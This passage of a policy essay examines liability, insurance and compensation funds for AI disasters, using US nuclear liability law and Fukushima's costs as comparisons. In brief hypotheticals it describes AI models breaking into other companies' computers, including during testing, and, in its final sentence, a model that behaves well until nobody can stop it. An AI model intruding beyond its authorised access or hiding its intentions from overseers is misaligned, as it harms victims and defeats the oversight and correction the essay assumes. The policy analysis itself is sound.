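Large charges could also make developers hide near misses. When a model breaks into another company's computers, the model's developer may be the only one that knows. Trout's approach, in which insurers inspect developers and raise their premiums after an incident, imposes a smaller penalty but gives developers less reason to hide incidents. Congress could combine the two approaches by reducing punitive damages for developers that report an incident promptly and reserving the largest awards for those that conceal one.

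Nuclear law leaves some room for Weil's approach. It bans punitive damages only when the government has to pay under an indemnity, so the plaintiffs in the Three Mile Island cases could seek them. If Congress gave AI developers a federal indemnity with the same ban, plaintiffs could not get punitive damages in the cases that the indemnity covered.

### The administration's position in autumn 2026

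The Trump administration has opposed relieving AI developers of liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on September 15, 2026, that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to hold AI creators liable for what they built (Bracken 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Pringle reported similar remarks a week later.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also supports holding developers financially responsible. Eastland says that Bessent and Sacks argue existing liability laws would work better than new rules. But those laws do not require a developer to have enough money to pay for a disaster, so relying on them alone would not solve the judgment-proof problem. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.

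At a White House meeting on November 12, officials from Trump's AI task force urged agencies to limit their penalties over cybersecurity incidents for at least the next 12 months, according to an unnamed official cited in 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026). The officials worried that the old enforcement standards discouraged companies from sharing important information. A month earlier, the same task force had threatened developers with unspecified consequences for failing to report.

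A limit on regulators' penalties is much narrower than Price-Anderson's cap because it does not reduce what a company owes its victims. For the same reason, it may not lead to many more reports. A developer that tells an agency about a break-in may escape a fine but give the hospital's lawyers the evidence they need. Congress could keep the report itself out of court while letting victims obtain the underlying logs, so that reporting an accident would not leave the developer in a much worse legal position than staying silent.

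## Whether the money would cover a Fukushima-scale loss

The American nuclear industry's $16.3 billion would cover less than a fifth of what Japan expects to spend on compensation and cleanup outside the Fukushima Daiichi plant. On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and a tsunami struck the plant, owned by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors released radioactive material. The disaster drove about 470,000 people from their homes, and more than 20,000 still have not returned, according to *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026).

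### What Fukushima has cost

Japan's Board of Audit reported the latest figures on November 5, 2026. TEPCO had paid ¥11.7 trillion by the end of March and expected to pay ¥13.8 trillion in all, according to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). Neither sum includes the cost of dismantling the plant, which the Board puts at at least ¥5.8 trillion. The Nation Thailand's *TEPCO books 903-B.-yen special loss over N-plant decommissioning* gives an expected total of ¥8 trillion for that work.

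The table converts the expected costs at ¥159.49 to the dollar, the rate in Japan IR's *Regarding Fund Allocation from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (page updated April 3, 2026).

| Cost | Yen | Dollars | Public liability in the US? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation to people and businesses | ¥8.46 trillion | $53.0 billion | Mostly |
| Decontamination outside the plant | ¥3.76 trillion | $23.5 billion | Probably in part |
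| Interim storage of contaminated waste | ¥1.55 trillion | $9.7 billion | Uncertain |
| Total outside the plant | ¥13.76 trillion | $86.3 billion | |
| Decommissioning the plant | ¥8 trillion | $50.2 billion | No |

Together these come to about ¥21.8 trillion. Guavanews' *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Estimated to Cost ¥23.4 Trillion* (2026) gives a total of ¥23.4 trillion, which equals the decommissioning estimate plus the ¥15.4 trillion Japan has made available for everything else.

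The dollar figures depend heavily on the exchange rate. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) converted ¥5 trillion of compensation to $50 billion, a rate of ¥100 to the dollar. At that rate, the costs outside the plant would be $138 billion, and the American fund would cover 12% of them instead of 19%.

The yen estimates have also kept rising. In 2016, the government raised its estimate of the total cost from ¥11 trillion to ¥21.5 trillion, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *12.1 trillion yen spent so far on Fukushima nuclear disaster* (2022). TEPCO's estimate for compensation and cleanup has grown by ¥1.4 trillion since 2021, and the Board of Audit expects it to grow further.

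An American court might not allow every claim that TEPCO has paid. By May 29, 2026, TEPCO had made about two million payments for harm connected with voluntary evacuation, averaging about $1,400 and totaling ¥449 billion, according to its *原子力損害賠償のお支払い状況等* (2026). It has also paid about ¥90 billion over the release of treated water from the plant since 2023, partly because other countries restricted imports of Japanese seafood. Many American states limit claims for lost income by people who suffered no injury or property damage.

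Coverage of cleanup costs is even less certain. In Japan, national and local governments decontaminated the land and billed TEPCO. The U.S. Code counts reasonable response costs of state and local governments as public liability but does not mention those of federal agencies, so licensees could dispute a federal bill. The fund clearly does not cover dismantling the reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires separate plant insurance of at least $1.06 billion, which is about 2% of the expected cost of dismantling at Fukushima.

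### One accident or three

The fund would be much larger if the law treated a disaster like Fukushima as three accidents. The Congressional Research Service calculates that releases from three American reactors at one site would have a combined liability limit of $47.8 billion. That is one $500 million primary policy plus $15.8 billion from the industry for each damaged reactor.

| Cost to cover | One accident ($16.3 billion) | Three accidents ($47.8 billion) |
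|---|---|---|
| Compensation to people and businesses | 31% | 90% |
| All costs outside the plant | 19% | 55% |

Licensees would have a $31.5 billion incentive to argue that one earthquake had caused one accident. If they lost, they would owe about $498 million per reactor, three times the usual maximum. The larger limit would help only if several reactors failed together. A release from a single reactor near a city could be just as expensive, but the fund would still be $16.3 billion.

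### How Japan paid

Japanese law makes the plant's operator, TEPCO, liable without limit and without proof of fault, and victims cannot sue its suppliers. But the law required TEPCO to arrange only a small amount of cover in advance. An indemnity contract with the government covered earthquakes, which private nuclear policies excluded. By July 2026 TEPCO had received ¥188.9 billion ($1.2 billion) under this contract, according to TEPCO (2026). That was 1.6% of the outside money the company had received for compensation. The other ¥11.5 trillion came from a state-backed fund that Japan created after the accident.

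The money reaches victims in several steps:

1. TEPCO asks the fund for money to cover its coming payments. It made its 171st request in July 2026.
2. The fund cashes in special government bonds. Japan has given it ¥15.4 trillion of them, after raising the limit from ¥13.5 trillion.
3. The government borrows from banks, one year at a time, to pay the fund. It borrowed ¥7.9 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year.
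4. The fund collects contributions from nuclear companies and passes its profits to the Treasury, which gradually recovers the money.

Japan's nuclear operators together contribute ¥194.6 billion a year. TEPCO pays ¥67.5 billion of this, so the other companies pay about ¥127 billion ($800 million) a year after an accident they did not cause. TEPCO also owes a special contribution that varies with its finances. It owed nothing for 2022, when it made a loss, ¥230 billion for 2023, and ¥40 billion for 2025.

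Japan created an industry pool much like Price-Anderson's, but only after the Fukushima accident. Unlike American licensees, Japanese companies did not know in advance the most they could owe for an accident. The delay helped victims in one way, because Japan could raise the fund's limit as the costs grew.

Recovering the money will probably take decades. The government also plans to recover ¥4 trillion by selling the fund's TEPCO shares at an average of ¥1,500 each, but the average price in the 2025 fiscal year was only ¥615. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Board of Audit projects Japan will recover the full ¥15.4 trillion in the 2050 fiscal year if everything goes to plan, or in 2065 if the share price and TEPCO's special contribution stay where they are. TEPCO's own contributions would supply about a third of the money in the first case and 37% in the second, even though its liability is unlimited.

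Taxpayers pay the interest on the government's loans. This cost only ¥50.8 billion through the 2025 fiscal year, because Japanese interest rates were close to zero for most of that time. At the March 2026 average rate of 1.287%, the interest would cost ¥101.9 billion a year, twice the total through fiscal 2025.

Although TEPCO lacked the money to pay, unlimited liability left victims with a legal claim against a company that the government decided to keep in business. Their claims could also grow. In December 2022, after courts ruled for evacuees in several lawsuits, a government committee widened its guidelines on compensation for mental suffering. TEPCO estimated that this would add ¥385 billion for about 1.48 million people, most of whom did not have to sue for it.

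Other plaintiffs have won less by suing. In one case, 221 evacuees sought ¥2.9 billion. On September 2, 2026, the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay some of them a total of about ¥90 million. 张 reports that the court rejected the evacuees' claims against the government, which Japan's Supreme Court had found not liable in 2022. The plaintiffs plan to appeal.

### How an American court would divide the money

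A US court would have to divide a fixed sum. Payments beyond the first 15%, about $2.4 billion, would need its approval. Under the U.S. Code, the court can approve them only if they follow an approved distribution plan or are unlikely to interfere with a later one. The 15% rule might not delay payments to victims much at first, since the primary insurance and the first year of assessments would provide only slightly more than $2.4 billion.

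The plan must set aside money for injuries, for property damage and for illnesses that may appear later. It must also decide which claims have priority. Suppose people had $53 billion of valid claims, the amount Japan expects to pay in compensation. Of this, $5 billion is for injuries and $48 billion is for property and lost income. If the court reserved $1.6 billion for later illnesses and treated all the other claims equally, each would receive

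($16.3 billion − $1.6 billion) / $53 billion ≈ 28 cents on the dollar

A family that lost a $300,000 house would get about $83,000. If the court paid injury claims in full first, $9.7 billion would remain for the other $48 billion of claims, and the family would get about $61,000.

The reserve for later illness would be the hardest part to set. $1.6 billion would provide $800,000 each if 2,000 people eventually proved that the accident had given them cancer, but only $80,000 each if 20,000 did. A larger reserve would protect people who fell ill later but take money from families who needed a new home immediately. The court would have to choose the amount decades before anyone knew how many successful cancer claims there would be, using the kind of uncertain dose estimates that divided the experts after Three Mile Island.

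Late claims would cause a similar problem. TEPCO has been unable to send forms to about 60,000 people eligible for the additional compensation, mostly because it does not know where they live. The company also promises not to reject claims solely because the legal deadline has passed. Under a fixed cap, every late claim would reduce what was left for other claimants. Japan's expansion of compensation in 2022 was worth about $2.4 billion, equal to 15% of the American fund.

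### Whether the cap is high enough

The argument that the cap is adequate relies mainly on larger losses being unlikely. Even Three Mile Island, the costliest American accident so far, cost liability insurers less than half of 1% of today's limit. Supporters can reasonably say that the fund covers the most likely accidents, and that preparing for a much larger one would burden the industry for little benefit.

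How convincing this is depends on the rate of accidents above the cap, which nobody knows. The table shows the chance of at least one such accident between now and 2065, when the Act's current extension ends, if all 95 reactors in the pool keep running.

| Chance per reactor each year | Chance by 2065 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.6% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.4% |

If the last row is right, raising the cap from $16.3 billion to Fukushima's $86.3 billion would also add an expected cost of only about $70,000 per reactor each year, less than a tenth of what a site pays for its primary insurance. The industry's better argument is that each reactor's maximum assessment would rise from $166 million to about $900 million, so a company with four reactors might owe $3.6 billion for another company's accident. Some owners could go bankrupt, and the pool would then fall short of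 its new limit.

Even if such an accident is unlikely, a loss like Fukushima's would leave the people near the plant $70 billion short, and only Congress could make up the difference. Japan's experience offers some hope, since its government raised money on this scale without being legally liable for the accident. But Japan was lending to a company that owed the compensation. American licensees would owe nothing above the cap, so Congress would have to spend tax money or impose a new charge on companies that had already paid everything they owed. Representatives of distant states might support the first large payment but lose interest before the victims were fully compensated.

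The cap would therefore cover an accident somewhat worse than Three Mile Island, but not another Fukushima. Whether that is acceptable depends less on how likely such a loss is than on how far victims should have to trust a future Congress to pay the rest.

### AI losses beside the nuclear fund

Japan expects to pay Fukushima's victims $53 billion. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could bear losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, so an AI disaster that cost as much as those payments would exceed that limit. They call risks too large for private insurers "societal-scale", and their examples are the collapse of critical infrastructure, systemic economic disruption, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

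A pandemic could cost far more, judging by the $16 trillion estimate for COVID-19 that Friedman cites. The table shows what a $16 billion AI fund would pay at different levels of loss. It also shows how many deaths would produce each loss if courts awarded a hypothetical $5 million per death and nothing else.

| Loss | Share the fund pays | Payment on a $100,000 claim | Equivalent number of deaths |
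|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 32% | $32,000 | 10,000 |
| $200 billion | 8% | $8,000 | 40,000 |
| $1 trillion | 1.6% | $1,600 | 200,000 |
| $16 trillion | 0.1% | $100 | 3.2 million |

A fund of this size could still cover the full losses from another $10 billion cyberattack like NotPetya. It could also compensate the families of 2,000 people killed by an AI-assisted pathogen, which would take $10 billion at the same rate. If losses reached $200 billion, it would provide little more than emergency money, and at $1 trillion the cost of checking claims might use up a noticeable part of each payment.

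No similar history exists for estimating how often losses of each size might occur. Insurers have invested in computer models of cyber catastrophes, and Trout and colleagues want the same for AI, including scenarios in which one model provider's failure harms thousands of businesses at once. Daniel Carpenter, writing in AI Frontiers, points out that the federal government already makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. The exercise could help Congress choose the size of a fund, though it would give better estimates of the damage from a particular attack than of the chance that someone will carry it out.

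Estimates of AI losses need the same separation as Fukushima's. Trout and colleagues describe a scenario in which $100 billion of direct damage costs the economy several trillion dollars. A $16 billion fund would pay 16% of the direct damage. Most of the lost output would never become a legal claim, because a shop that closes during a recession cannot normally sue the company whose accident caused the recession. Comparing the fund with the several-trillion-dollar loss therefore makes it look even less adequate than it is, although people would still bear the losses they could not claim for.

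### Paying for an AI disaster the Japanese way

Congress could wait for a disaster and then copy Japan by advancing the money and recovering it from the industry. If it borrowed $200 billion at 4% interest and charged six developers $2 billion each per year, the first $12 billion would cover that year's $8 billion in interest and repay $4 billion of the debt. With the same payment every year, the developers would need about 28 years to repay the debt and would pay roughly $336 billion in all. If they could afford only $1.3 billion each per year, their payments would not cover the interest.

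Japan can plan for repayments in 2050 because people will still need electricity and its utilities will probably still exist. Few investors would predict that six particular AI companies will last that long. If some failed, the survivors would have to pay more or taxpayers would bear the loss. Congress could charge whichever companies sell frontier AI services each year, rather than naming them in advance. This would spread the debt over new entrants, but it would also make them pay for a disaster that happened before they existed.

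Agreeing on assessments in advance, as Price-Anderson does, is better for prevention, since a charge invented after a disaster cannot have made anyone more careful before it. But Japan's approach can provide far more money than companies would agree to owe beforehand. An AI law could use both, with a fixed pool for the first losses and a government loan ready for the rest. Less of the victims' compensation would then depend on politics, though most of it still would in larger disasters.

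### Losses that no fund could pay for

Compensation requires survivors to claim it, courts to award it and an economy in which money still has value. Human extinction would leave none of these. A disaster that killed much of the population might leave survivors with valid claims but nobody able to pay them.

A fund could not deter a developer from risking extinction either, because a developer whose model killed everyone would never have to pay. Its owners and staff would also die, which gives them a stronger reason to be careful than any fine. If they took the risk anyway, they would presumably believe that it was very small or that a competitor would take it if they did not, and a larger fund would not change either belief.

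Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but suggest that insuring related risks may help control the risk of extinction. Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing extinction. Full insurance for the smaller accident would cost about $100 million a year before expenses. If a $50 million safety measure removed the flaw, the developer would buy it to save on the premium, which would also remove the extinction risk from that flaw.

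If the measure cost $500 million, the premium would not be enough to make the developer adopt it, even though a 1-in-100,000 annual chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected 80,000 deaths a year. Getting the developer to adopt it would require a charge that developers paid before any such catastrophe, such as Trout's fee for each training run or Weil's punitive damages after a near miss. Regulators could also forbid the training run.

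Insurance and punitive damages also depend on smaller accidents happening first, from the same cause as the largest one. If a model broke into computers during its tests, insurers and courts could respond before a larger accident. But a model that behaved well until nobody could stop it would cause no earlier accident, and its developer might have paid the lowest premium in the industry.
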